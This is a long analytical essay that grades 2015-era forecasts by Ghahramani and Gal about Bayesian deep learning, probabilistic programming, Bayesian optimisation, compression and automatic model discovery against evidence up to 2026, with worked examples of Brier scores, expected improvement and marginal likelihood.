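Kott and Perconti similarly graded forecasts by whether a weapon was ready, not whether an army had bought it, because purchases depend on politics as well as technology. By their standard, a Bayesian neural network that works in realistic tests is a success even if no company deploys it. That standard seems suitable for claims about method but not for claims about adoption.

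A forecast that mentions a decade is given ten years, so Ghahramani's "coming decade" ended in May 2025. Some allowance for lateness is normal. Armstrong and his co-authors gave Kurzweil two extra years, and Mullins's rule would add three to a ten-year forecast. By either standard, a development that arrived by October 2026 still counts. Claims with no deadline are also judged as of October 2026, although for them "not met" can only mean "not yet".

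A claim is "partly met" only if a distinct part of it came true, or if it came true for some of the systems it covered. Continued research does not even partly meet a claim about adoption. This standard is stricter than the one behind Kott and Perconti's 89%. A claim is "untestable" if no plausible evidence could contradict it. The number of untestable claims should appear next to any hit rate, because leaving them out can raise the rate noticeably, as with Kurzweil.

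### Hedges, hopes and hindsight

Researchers have handled hedges in different ways. Kott and Perconti removed them, turning statements of the form "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" into "X will be available". Mullins excluded forecasts with words such as "perhaps". Ghahramani wrote that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary". Removing the "could" would hold him to a claim he never made, while excluding the sentence would lose one of his more interesting ideas. It is fairer to score whether probabilistic programming proved revolutionary and note the "could" beside the score, so that a failure counts less against him.

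A hope should not be scored as a forecast, because someone can hope for an outcome without thinking it likely. Gal hoped that his framework would start a new field, but he did not say how likely he thought that was. Gelman's design idea should not be scored as a forecast either.

A forecast scored as "not met" may still have been reasonable when it was made, though this is easy to miss in hindsight. Armstrong and his co-authors discuss the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were badly wrong, but they were leading experts with a detailed plan, and in 1955 their estimate would have seemed the most reliable available. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background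 in AI, was much more accurate about how hard these problems would be.

Hindsight can also affect the tests. Anyone who writes a test in 2026 already knows which systems succeeded, and could define "central" so that the forecast either passes or fails. Taking definitions from the forecaster's own text makes this harder but still possible.

Fair scoring also depends on which forecasts are chosen. Muehlhauser observed that believers in long-range forecasting tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. Mullins tried to avoid this by extracting as many forecasts as possible from each document. For Ghahramani's review, that means scoring the forecast about data compression as well as the more famous one that probabilistic machine learning would become central to AI.

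Even a complete list of forecasts leaves out what the forecasters failed to predict. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked the "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* had selected over the years. Only four had annual sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies that the magazine had not selected had large sales. Kott and Perconti made no such count of omissions, which they considered a serious limitation of their study. Scores for Ghahramani's forecasts will not reflect his decision to set aside word prediction.

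### The "central role" sentence, step by step

Ghahramani ended his 2015 review by predicting that probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role in the development of" AI systems as they grow more powerful. Most published gradings would have left out this forecast. Kott and Perconti excluded statements as vague as "growing role of information", and Mullins required a clear time frame.

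In the sentence before the "central role" forecast, Ghahramani wrote that intelligence relies on understanding and acting in an uncertain world, which is a claim about what intelligence needs. The forecast is a claim about adoption, because it is about what people will use to build AI.

Ghahramani's sentence has no date, but the word "continue" makes it a forecast that an existing state of affairs would persist. Under Mullins's rule for such forecasts, such as one that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000, the researchers checked whether the forecast was true in the forecast year, not when it had first become true. The equivalent for Ghahramani's sentence is to check whether probabilistic modelling is central in late 2026.

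"Central" also needs a test, and a reasonable one is whether the most capable systems would stop working, or work much worse, without their probabilistic part.

Under the broad reading, the claim holds. Training a language model consists largely of raising the probability it assigns to the words that actually came next, and the model normally writes by choosing words according to these probabilities.

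Under the narrow reading, a frontier system would have to depend on a posterior over its parameters or structure for the forecast to be met. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no attempt to use the methods they needed at frontier scale. They had particular methods in mind, but this is still hard to reconcile with such posteriors being central. On this evidence, the score is "not met".

The narrow score is open to two objections. The weaker one is that "in the development of" could include tools that engineers use while building a system, such as Bayesian optimisation for tuning the training process. These tools play a supporting role at most, because a system tuned in some other way would probably still work. The stronger objection is that Ghahramani's stated focus on problems where uncertainty is a key ingredient may extend to his last sentence. If it does, the narrow reading needs a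 separate score for each field he had in mind, such as personalised medicine or scientific modelling.

A score of "met" under the broad reading deserves limited credit. Muehlhauser noted that forecasters can get many predictions right by making only easy ones, and suggested comparing them with a naive baseline. The baseline here is a forecast of no change, which would have scored just as well because neural networks already produced probabilities in 2015.

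Mullins's researchers had a similar difficulty with a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so they assumed they were probably misinterpreting the forecast. The same reasoning suggests that Ghahramani meant more than the broad reading. But "continue" implies that he was describing something that already existed, and he called an ordinary translation network a probabilistic model, so both scores should stand.

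### What missing probabilities cost

A hit rate doesn't show whether forecasters were as confident as they should have been. Muehlhauser gives the example of someone who is right half the time, which is a poor result for predictions held with 90% confidence and exactly what one would expect at 50%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, takes this into account:

Brier score = (p − o)²

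Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the claim comes true | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose six of a forecaster's ten claims come true. Her hit rate is 60% whatever probabilities she gave, but her average score depends on them. If she gave each claim a probability of 0.9, her average score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 0.5 every time. If she gave each claim 0.6, her average is 0.24.

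Ghahramani gave no probabilities, and his wording is a poor substitute. People use words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, and fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" arrived on time. Muehlhauser mentioned a proposed method for inferring probabilities from imprecise language, but he wanted it validated further before relying on it.

If "will continue" meant a probability of 0.9, the "central role" sentence gets a Brier score of 0.81 under the narrow reading and 0.01 under the broad one. If it meant 0.6, the scores are 0.36 and 0.16. Most of that range comes from guesses about what Ghahramani meant and how sure he was. Scoring claims as met or not met avoids guessing at his confidence, but it can't show whether he was overconfident.

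## Did leading AI systems adopt Bayesian neural networks?

On the narrow reading, leading AI systems had probably not adopted Bayesian neural networks by late 2026. The most useful evidence comes from researchers who develop Bayesian methods, because they reported slow adoption even though they had good reason to announce a success. There is less evidence about specialised products in medicine and driving. The forecasts were somewhat more accurate for scientific research.

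### What would count as adoption

A frontier system would count as using a Bayesian neural network if it kept a posterior over some or all of its weights and used it when answering. It could do this by averaging the predictions of several sampled weight settings or by running a deep ensemble. For a language model, an ensemble of five would require training five networks, running all of them at every step and averaging their probabilities for the next word.

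Some common techniques resemble Bayesian neural networks but don't count as Bayesian. A developer can run one network on the same question ten times and take the most common answer. The answers differ because the program picks words at random. Since they all come from the same weights, their spread doesn't measure uncertainty about which weights are right. Training with dropout doesn't count either, unless dropout stays on when the network makes predictions.

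Developers describe frontier systems in technical reports and system cards, which document a model's abilities and risks. If one of these described a posterior over weights, that would settle the question for that model. Failure to mention one is only weak evidence that a model lacks it, because companies keep much of their engineering secret and could use a small ensemble in a product without disclosing it. Outsiders can only estimate even the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The blog post *Bayesian DL & UQ Part 7* (seongokryu, 2026) cites an estimate of more than a trillion parameters.

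A secret ensemble of full-size models is less plausible. Papamarkou and colleagues noted in 2024 that even industry leaders were running short of the processors needed to train a single large model.

### Reports from inside the field

Papamarkou and 24 co-authors argued in their position paper that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. But they described its mainstream adoption as "sluggish" in both research and applications, and called Bayesian approaches to language models "relatively unexplored". They named scalability as the main obstacle. The best approximate methods could handle networks with millions of parameters, while foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, had billions.

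The authors had mixed incentives. Most of them work on Bayesian methods and would have gained from pointing to a famous system that used one. But they were arguing that AI developers were missing something, which is easier to argue if few developers use the methods. They also admitted that the field still needed more meaningful applications to show convincingly that its principles went beyond proof of concept, and that admission is harder to explain as advocacy.

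In November 2024, Ghahramani, by then at Google DeepMind, helped organise a week-long seminar on the same problem at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. He is also one of the four editors of the seminar's report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (Fortuin, Khan and colleagues). Its abstract says that Bayesian deep learning methods often fall below expectations and "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". This is probably the closest thing to a retrospective judgement under Ghahramani's name, though the wording may not be his. It came nine and a half years after his review and concerns only one branch of the methods covered there.

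Seminar participants also discussed which applications might convince practitioners to use Bayesian methods, and they hoped for a Bayesian equivalent of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. That they needed this discussion suggests that no leading AI system already depended on a posterior over its weights. They also debated the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Supporters argued that Bayesian methods had to reach that scale to stay relevant, while opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data.

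Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London told the seminar that non-probabilistic approaches dominated large foundation models, and that most Bayesian neural networks needed far too many computing resources to compete. She expected the impression that they always need more resources to become false "in the near future". Her group had designed Bayesian networks that in theory need less time and memory than ordinary ones, but had not yet achieved the time saving on real hardware. Like many forecasts from a decade earlier, hers gave no date.

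Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol questioned whether developers need Bayesian methods for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He argued that if the network is trained on each piece of text only once, the ordinary maximum likelihood objective is equivalent to Bayesian model averaging, because overfitting is not a concern. If he is right, developers have been getting some of the benefit of Bayesian methods without trying. The narrow score would stay the same, since the finished model still has one set of weights and nobody can check how much several plausible sets disagree.

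Later statements support the same conclusion, but in less detail. MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, hosted a follow-up workshop in October 2025. In the announcement, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the organisers repeated the complaint that large deep learning systems often cannot produce calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind released a podcast episode with Ghahramani about the mathematics of uncertainty. In promotional notes for the episode, reproduced by the podcast directory moon.fm, a producer rather than Ghahramani describes today's AI as apparently lacking "self-doubt" and asks whether better machine uncertainty is one of the missing pieces. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, so if there were a posterior over Gemini's weights, the episode would have been an obvious place to mention it.

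None of these statements is conclusive, because employees of AI companies can't reveal trade secrets at a seminar and the most detailed accounts date from 2024. But the statements agree with one another and with what Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025, so the score for adoption by frontier systems is "not met".

### Bayesian parts for language models

Researchers have applied Bayesian methods to parts of language models. The most promising use is in fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a trained model to a narrower task. Low-rank adaptation, a popular fine-tuning technique, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In the Bayesian version, only the additional weights get a posterior, so the calculation stays manageable even if the original network has hundreds of billions of parameters. Aitchison also argued at Dagstuhl that Bayesian methods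 are easier to apply during fine-tuning.

A commercial model that relied on such a posterior would partly meet the narrow reading. The examples Papamarkou and colleagues cite are research papers, which show that the technique exists but give little evidence of whether any company uses it.

Bayesian methods can also help to train a model that is not itself Bayesian. To teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, developers pay people to compare pairs of answers. A 2024 paper from Gal's group at Oxford addresses how to choose the most informative pairs. Gal and three colleagues reported that earlier attempts to do this with Bayesian active learning had disappointing results. They found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty led the program to request redundant comparisons, and they proposed a selection rule to avoid this. A frontier developer could use such a rule and still release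 a model with a single set of weights.

Several of the forecasters tried to add uncertainty estimates to large models. In 2022 Tran, Ghahramani, Gal and more than twenty colleagues presented Plex, a set of extensions to pretrained vision and language models. Besides accuracy, they tested other aspects of reliability, such as whether a model could decline to answer when it was likely to be wrong and whether it could recognise unfamiliar kinds of input. The tests covered ten types of task and 40 data sets. Plex is good evidence that these researchers took their forecasts seriously and that some of them had a large company's resources, but it doesn't show that the company used Plex in its products.

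### Medicine, cars and critical systems

Gal's forecasts about safety concerned particular uses of AI, so the absence of Bayesian methods from chatbots doesn't count against them. The forecasts can be tested, if we ignore the "might" in his "might be key", by checking whether systems in regular use rely on estimates of uncertainty in a neural network's parameters to avoid harm. Documentation of such a mechanism in a diagnostic product, a production car or a plant controller would be good evidence that they do.

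Researchers have worked on this most in medicine. In 2021 Gal, Tran and seven colleagues published a benchmark in which software examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Because they thought researchers were still testing Bayesian methods on unrealistic problems, they used two public collections of images and designed tasks that require reliable uncertainty estimates to do well. They wrote that existing methods "fall short of" the promise of making deep learning reliable where safety matters. Five years after his thesis, Gal agreed that the methods were not yet good enough for the kind of use he had described.

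A speaker biography of Gal is more favourable. According to the undated text, which the Peruvian university UCSP published for an event, industry and academia have deployed his tools "widely", including in medical applications, robotics and astronomy, and at NASA. This may well be true of research projects and trials. But speaker biographies are promotional, and the passage names no medical product and gives no number of users. It also doesn't distinguish between a hospital that refers patients based on a network's uncertainty and a laboratory that tried the software once.

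There is even less evidence for cars. In a position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues list the fields in which Bayesian deep learning has shown "substantial potential", citing five works on healthcare, the latest from 2023, but only one on self-driving, from 2017. This suggests that they had no well-known deployment in cars to cite. However, their citations aren't a survey of the car industry, and a manufacturer might not publish its methods.

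Gal's third group of examples, in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, included sorting letters, running nuclear plants and high-frequency trading, where one strange order from a program could cause a disaster. He noted that engineers can formally verify a program made of fixed rules before they use it, but not one that has learned its behaviour from data. He suggested handing uncertain cases to a person, or letting a simple, fast model decide the easy cases and passing the rest to a slower, better model. The second approach needs a score that rises when the fast model is likely to be wrong, and a posterior over weights is one of several ways to get one.

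The same is true of medical referrals. Conformal prediction, which doesn't need a posterior, uses past cases with known answers to decide how many possible answers to report for a new case. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses. It can look up the score its network gave the correct diagnosis on each scan and choose a cutoff that about 90% of those scores passed. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis above the cutoff. The hospital can let a scan with one listed diagnosis go ahead and send a scan with four to a specialist.

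Papamarkou and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a competitor to Bayesian methods that produces well-calibrated uncertainties. Fortuin wrote in his summary of the Dagstuhl seminar that researchers with inflated hopes for Bayesian methods often overlook such simpler alternatives. The 90% guarantee holds only if new patients statistically resemble the old ones, so it does not cover the cases that worried Gal most, such as a structure on a scan that the system has never encountered. A Bayesian neural network might do better there, but only if its approximate posterior is good far from the training data.

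The table scores Gal's forecasts on the narrow reading, along with two other claims from his thesis.

| Gal's claim | Hedge | Score | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty prevents harm in medical diagnosis | "Might be key" | Not met | Moderate; his own group reported a shortfall in 2021 |
| Model uncertainty prevents harm in self-driving cars | "Might be key" | Not met | Low; rests on general reports of slow adoption |
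| Model uncertainty prevents harm in critical systems and trading | "Might be key" | Not met | Low; rests on the same general reports |
| Active learning cuts the labels needed by orders of magnitude | None | Partly met | Moderate; his digit experiment showed a two- to threefold saving over random choice |
| Joining Bayesian models to deep networks answers open questions about how language works | "Could" | Not met | Moderate; Bayesian work on language models was still sparse in 2024 |

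One documented product could raise either low-confidence score to "partly met". The biography might already justify raising the medicine score, if the uses it mentions include routine clinical decisions.

The claim about language in the last row comes from *Future Research*. Papamarkou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to establish reproducible and interpretable Bayesian inferences from deep networks. Even specialists, then, had not yet fully achieved the interpretability that Gal wanted to borrow from Bayesian models.

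### Use in scientific research

Scientists have more reason than chatbot companies to use Bayesian methods. Their experiments are expensive, their data sets are often small, and a good estimate of uncertainty can help them decide what to measure next. Papamarkou and colleagues cite work in drug discovery, single-cell biology, astrophysics, climate science and several other fields.

The blogger seongokryu describes a typical case from 2019. He used a Bayesian neural network with a few hundred thousand parameters to screen molecules by computer for activity against EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The network learned how much dropout to use in each layer, and keeping dropout on at test time gave him a distribution of predictions for each molecule. He used the uncertainty in these predictions to choose molecules. By his own account, which covers only one project, the hit rate rose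 by 138%. If ordinary screening would have found 10 active molecules in every 1,000 candidates, this method would have found about 24.

The network in his example is also much smaller than frontier AI models. Llama 3.1, an open language model he mentions for comparison, has 405 billion parameters, roughly a million times as many.

In 2023 Leo Klarner and colleagues took a different Bayesian approach to drug discovery. They built knowledge of drug-like molecules into a prior over functions, so that a network would make more sensible predictions about compounds unlike those it had trained on. They tested the method on antimalarial data and reported substantially better accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

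Papamarkou and colleagues wrote that Gaussian processes, rather than Bayesian neural networks, remain the preferred Bayesian approach in computationally demanding settings such as scientific discovery. A fair score for Ghahramani should count this use, because a Gaussian process keeps a posterior over functions and so satisfies the narrow reading. He also discussed Gaussian processes at length in 2015.

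If his "central role" sentence applies only to problems where uncertainty is a key ingredient, its score for scientific modelling is "partly met". Scientists in several fields use probabilistic models as he described, but a score of "met" would need evidence that these methods are central to scientific modelling in general. A preference for Gaussian processes over other Bayesian methods doesn't show that.

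### A field did form

Gal's hope of founding a new field stays out of the tally of forecasts, but most of what he hoped for happened.

A research community had begun to form by the time Gal finished his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In a blog post introducing the thesis, he mentioned a field that people already called Bayesian deep learning, and the machine-learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on it in 2016. The workshop was still running in 2021, when Gal and his colleagues presented their retina benchmark there. That year the conference, by then renamed NeurIPS, also accepted the benchmark for its main programme on data sets.

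The community has stayed active since then. Researchers who met at Dagstuhl wanted to add a benchmark track to their yearly symposium on approximate Bayesian inference, and discussed a summer school and a virtual seminar. In July 2026, Gal spoke at a workshop on uncertainty in AI agents, according to the conference page *Yarin Gal invited talk* (2026).

Counts of conference papers would be difficult to interpret as a measure of the field's growth. A title search for "Bayesian" would include papers on Bayesian optimisation, which often involve no neural network, and would miss relevant papers such as Plex, which Gal's group lists under Bayesian deep learning. A fair count would also have to be a share of all papers, because machine-learning conferences have grown enormously. A rising share would show more research, but that could happen without any company using the methods.

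How much credit Gal's framework deserves is debatable. His thesis traces Bayesian neural networks to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s, and other groups were developing new approximations at the same time. Gal contributed a method that engineers could apply to networks they already had, which probably attracted people who would not have used the older techniques.

Researchers in the field are now quite open about its problems. Fortuin warned that over-promising could make researchers lose faith in Bayesian approaches. In *Bayesian deep learning, at DTU PhD school*, Hauberg offered doctoral students in Denmark a route from the basics "through why it fails, towards something sensible". He told them he wanted to convey the difficulties of the problem and hoped to make it easier for them to be sceptical.

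## What became of the research areas and companies that were expected to lead?

By 2026 probabilistic programming had the clearest record of the five research areas in Ghahramani's 2015 review. Scientists and statisticians use it widely, but it did not become a basis for leading AI systems. His forecast about data compression, as worded, was almost certain to come true. Researchers have also built AI systems that write statistical models, as he suggested they might, but these start from a language model rather than his group's method.

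The table scores what he wrote about each area. "Open" marks a claim that could be tested but has no score yet.

| Area | Claim in 2015 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic programming | Could prove revolutionary for scientific modelling | Partly met |
| Probabilistic programming | Could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence | Not met |
| Bayesian optimisation | No separate forecast | Nothing to score |
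| Data compression | Future advances will come with probabilistic machine learning | Met on the broad reading, open on the narrow one |
| Automatic model discovery | May ultimately result in AI systems for data science | Partly met |
| Hierarchical models | Personal predictions need a linked model for each person | Open |

### How probabilistic programming works

Pfeffer (2019), in *Probabilistic Programming*, illustrated the split between model and inference engine with a corner kick in football. His program makes these random choices:

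- The centre forward is tall with probability 0.3, and the cross is accurate with probability 0.5.
- If both are true, the header is good with probability 0.8. Otherwise that probability is 0.1.
- The goalkeeper is good with probability 0.6.
- A good header against a poor goalkeeper produces a goal with probability 0.7. In all other cases, the probability of a goal is 0.3.

Suppose the team scores, and we want to know whether the header was good. The simplest engine runs the program many times, discards the runs without a goal, and counts how many of the rest include a good header. Out of 1,000 runs, about 333 would end in a goal, and about 94 of those would include a good header. The probability of a good header therefore rises from 0.21 to 0.28. In the same runs, the probability that the goalkeeper was good falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

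The engine isn't specific to football, so trying a different model only requires changing the program. But discarding runs that don't match the data becomes unworkable when the data is detailed, because almost no run matches exactly. Practical engines use better methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Ghahramani described a trade-off between speed and generality. Stan, BUGS and Infer.NET could express only some models, but inference in them could be much faster than in more general languages such as Church, Anglican and Pfeffer's Figaro. Many of the general languages could in principle represent any computable probability distribution, and much of the research at the time went into making them fast.

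### DARPA's programme

DARPA (2013) launched Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML) in March 2013. The agency complained that even teams of experts made "painfully slow progress" because they lacked tools. A month later, Cronin (2013) asked in *What is probabilistic programming?* whether the effort would succeed and how long that would take.

According to DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning*, the programme (PPAML) was to run for 46 months. Its five aims were shorter code, faster and cheaper development, more sophisticated models that included expert knowledge, less need for expertise in machine learning, and models that worked across many fields and tools. DARPA also hoped for applications that would need less data and give more accurate results. Charles River Analytics, the research company where Pfeffer developed Figaro, announced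 a PPAML contract worth over $5.7 million.

The World Economic Forum's *A breakthrough in programming for artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that MIT researchers had written computer-vision programs of under 50 lines that were competitive with conventional systems of thousands of lines on some standard tasks. But shorter code was not enough to make such programs the standard in computer vision. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, wrote that deep learning had come to dominate image recognition after 2012.

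The best evidence for more sophisticated models comes from a test that Pfeffer reported. Software received a log of someone's actions on a Windows computer, such as sending an email or opening a file, and had to identify which of six tasks each action belonged to, even when the person switched between tasks. Pfeffer's program kept a list of active tasks and assumed that at each step the user continued one, switched to another, or started a new one. A third party found that it identified over 80% of the tasks correctly when the user did them one at a time and over 70% when they were mixed. A method from an earlier DARPA programme identified less than 50% and could not handle mixed tasks. This was a clear improvement, although six tasks is a small test.

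Contractors also made inference faster. Stanford University's *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), the final report on its part of PPAML, describes an engine that stores earlier results. When the engine changes one random choice, it recomputes only what the change affects instead of rerunning the whole program. This made each step 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.

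The Stanford team also worked on amortised inference, training a neural network to approximate posteriors directly so the engine doesn't have to start from scratch for each question. In one computer-graphics application, networks trained to guide the random choices produced acceptable results up to ten times faster.

DARPA was less successful at reducing the expertise users needed. Pfeffer said in a talk that beginners had quickly built an application that modelled terrain for army logistics, but that the number of algorithms to choose from and configure was still a barrier for non-experts in machine learning. In 2019, six years after the programme began, Stanford University still described use by non-experts as a "promise" that needed breakthroughs in efficient inference.

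*Probabilistic Programming with Sufficient Statistics for faster Bayesian Computation* (2025) is more positive, stating that Stan, PyMC and similar languages have "removed this barrier" for applied practitioners who want to do Bayesian analyses. Both accounts can be right, because a biologist with some statistical training no longer has to write an inference algorithm, while a programmer without that training still has to choose a sensible model and recognise when the algorithm has failed.

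Most of these results come from the contractors, who had reason to present them favourably. Alspector and Dietterich, who offer a slightly more distant view, chose four threads to illustrate DARPA's influence on machine learning and did not include probabilistic programming. Two of the four are older kinds of probabilistic modelling, so the omission does not reflect a general preference for neural networks. PPAML had ended only a few years earlier, which may be one reason for the omission.

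The programme partly met its aims. It produced shorter programs, faster engines and at least one independently tested improvement, but probabilistic programming did not make machine learning easy for non-experts.

### The languages in use today

*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes Stan as "perhaps the most widely used" probabilistic programming language, citing nearly 300,000 downloads of its interface for R, a statistics language. The forecasting tool Prophet uses Stan. According to *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), Stan is probably the most common choice in Bayesian causal inference, which estimates the effects of treatments or policies. Stan's developers say it has thousands of users in science, engineering and business, and its website announced a five-day conference in Uppsala for August 2026.

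Ghahramani had listed Stan among the restricted languages. It can't express every possible model, and its users have to organise their programs into blocks, which makes code harder to reuse. In return, Stan can use the slope of a probability distribution to explore that distribution efficiently. Stan's popularity suggests that many scientists needed a fast way to fit ordinary statistical models more than a language that could express any model.

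*Stress-Testing Assumptions* also agrees with Ghahramani about the original problem, stating that it is infeasible to code a sampling method from scratch for every new analysis. His expectation that an engine would replace months of programming was largely correct for this kind of work.

Ghahramani was less right about bugs. He called deriving and coding an inference method the most "bug-prone" step in modelling, and an inference engine does remove many of those errors, but users can still make mistakes in the model itself. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, warn that a faulty program may run without crashing but give a wrong posterior with a believable average.

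Their first example is a short PyMC program that estimates how many organisms a liquid contains. A laboratory repeatedly dilutes the liquid and counts the samples in which something grows. Before seeing any data, the modeller should check that vague assumptions about the concentration lead to vague predictions about growth. Jarma and colleagues report that even this textbook model has a small bug at this step.

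They took 17 checks from *Statistical Rethinking*, a popular textbook by Richard McElreath, and turned them into automatic tests. They tried the tests on 59 models from academic and industrial sources and found realistic uses for all 17. They write that such tests are still rare, despite the "heavy use" of probabilistic programming for data analysis in research and engineering.

That heavy use is mainly why the forecast about scientific modelling is scored as "partly met". Calling the languages "revolutionary" would require evidence that they changed how scientists in general build models, and many scientists used Bayesian statistics before these tools existed. Industry seems to have been slower to adopt the languages. When researchers introduced a way to compare them in Facebook AI's *PPL Bench* (2020), they still hoped to "encourage wider industrial deployments".

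The forecast for machine intelligence is scored "not met". The largest AI models are trained by gradient descent, and frontier developers are not known to build them as probabilistic programs. This also counts against the expectation that automatic inference would "massively accelerate" the deployment of machine learning systems. Deployment did accelerate, but mostly through neural networks.

### Bayesian optimisation

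Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of something that is expensive to test. For a drug, the setting might be its chemical structure and the result its effectiveness. For a neural network, the settings include how large a step to take in training, and the result is the accuracy of the trained network. The method repeats a loop:

1. Fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. This surrogate model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every setting that nobody has tried.
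2. Use an acquisition function to score how useful it would be to try each setting.
3. Test the setting with the highest score, add the result to the data, and start again.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far, counting anything worse as zero. If the surrogate predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best result so far is b, the formula is:

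EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best network so far is 90% accurate. The surrogate predicts 90.5% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 89% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvement is about 0.54 points for A and 0.76 for B. The loop tries B next, even though A has the higher predicted accuracy, because B has a real chance of being much better. A loop that used only point estimates would choose A.

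Ghahramani wrote that the best global optimisation methods of 2015 already worked this way, and that tuning neural networks was a recent "high-impact application". He made no separate prediction about how these methods would develop, so only his general forecast of substantial advances in the coming decade applies to them.

In 2015 Twitter bought Whetlab, a start-up that used Bayesian optimisation to help design neural networks. In 2017 WIRED reported that the method was already helping websites decide which advertisements to show. Google used Gaussian processes to help control its high-altitude internet balloons, which suggests that Gaussian processes also had practical uses beyond optimisation.

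Choosing each trial takes computation, so the method makes sense only when the trials themselves are expensive. Training a frontier model is so expensive, however, that a developer can't repeat the full run dozens of times. The developer has to run trials on smaller models and assume that the best settings carry over to the large one. Laboratory experiments may suit the method better, since each trial tests the actual system being studied. That would fit with the continuing preference for Gaussian processes in scientific discovery that Papamarkou and colleagues reported in 2024.

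### Data compression

A compressor can save space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4.

Suppose a text file uses 8 bits for each character. A model that always gives the actual next character a probability of 1/4 could compress it to 2 bits per character, or 25% of the original size. If a better model raised that probability to 1/2, the file would shrink to 12.5%.

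A language model does the same kind of prediction. Apart from the choice of units, the loss that developers minimise in training is the number of bits the model would need to encode the training text. Improving a model's next-word prediction therefore also improves how well it could compress text.

The Sequence Memoizer and PPM-DP, the Bayesian compressors that Ghahramani praised, learn a file's patterns while reading it, and their predictions can become more complex as more data arrive. The program that decompresses the file can learn the same patterns as it goes, so nobody has to send a large model along with the file.

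To compress text with a pretrained language model, the sender and the receiver both need a copy of the model. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so sending it with a single compressed book would make no sense. Using the model might be worthwhile for two people who already had it or who wanted to exchange an enormous amount of text. A compression rate for a language model therefore means little unless it is clear whether the model's own size counts. Running a large network for every word is also far slower than using an ordinary compressor such as gzip.

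On the broad reading, the compression forecast was almost impossible to prove wrong. Ghahramani observed that all commonly used lossless compressors, including gzip, can be viewed as probabilistic models of sequences. On that view, almost any better compressor would count as a better probabilistic model. The forecast is scored as "met" but deserves little credit.

The narrow reading is a testable prediction. If a language model with one fixed set of weights beat the Bayesian compressors in a fair test, that would be evidence against the prediction. A fair test would compare their compression rates on the same files, counting the size of the decompressor, and would report the running time.

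### Automatic model discovery

Ghahramani's group designed the Automatic Statistician to do some of a human analyst's work. It starts with simple building blocks for a Gaussian process, such as a smooth curve, a repeating pattern, a trend or random noise. A grammar specifies how to combine them into larger models. The program searches through the combinations and describes the best one in English.

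For one set of sulphuric acid data from roughly 1960 to 1995, the program found nine components that added up to the observed curve. They included a very smooth trend, a pattern that repeated every year, and a constant that applied only from 1964 until 1990. The first four components explained 90.5% of the variation. After the sixth, the error on data held back for testing barely fell, and the program reported that the remaining components might be noise or artefacts of its own search. It also reported a statistically significant mismatch between the data and the first component.

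To compare models of different complexity, the program mainly uses the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over all its possible parameter settings:

P(D | m) = ∫ P(D | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ

A coin example shows why the average matters. Suppose ten tosses give six heads, in a particular order. A model that assumes the coin is fair gives this sequence a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. A more flexible model treats every possible bias as equally likely. It fits better at its best setting, a 0.6 chance of heads, where the sequence has a probability of 0.0012. But its average probability over all biases is only 0.00043, which is lower than the fair-coin model's. If the tosses had given nine heads, the flexible model's average would have been about nine times higher than the fair-coin model's probability. The marginal likelihood therefore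 favours a more complex model only when the data justify it.

Google funded the Automatic Statistician, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge article about trust in machines. Ghahramani still listed the project as a current area of research in his 2018 talk *Deep dive into probabilistic machine learning*, more than a year after he had promised an imminent release.

DARPA funded related work in its Data Driven Discovery programme. In the final report on its part of the programme, the University of Oxford summarised the main deliverables as a "proof of concept".

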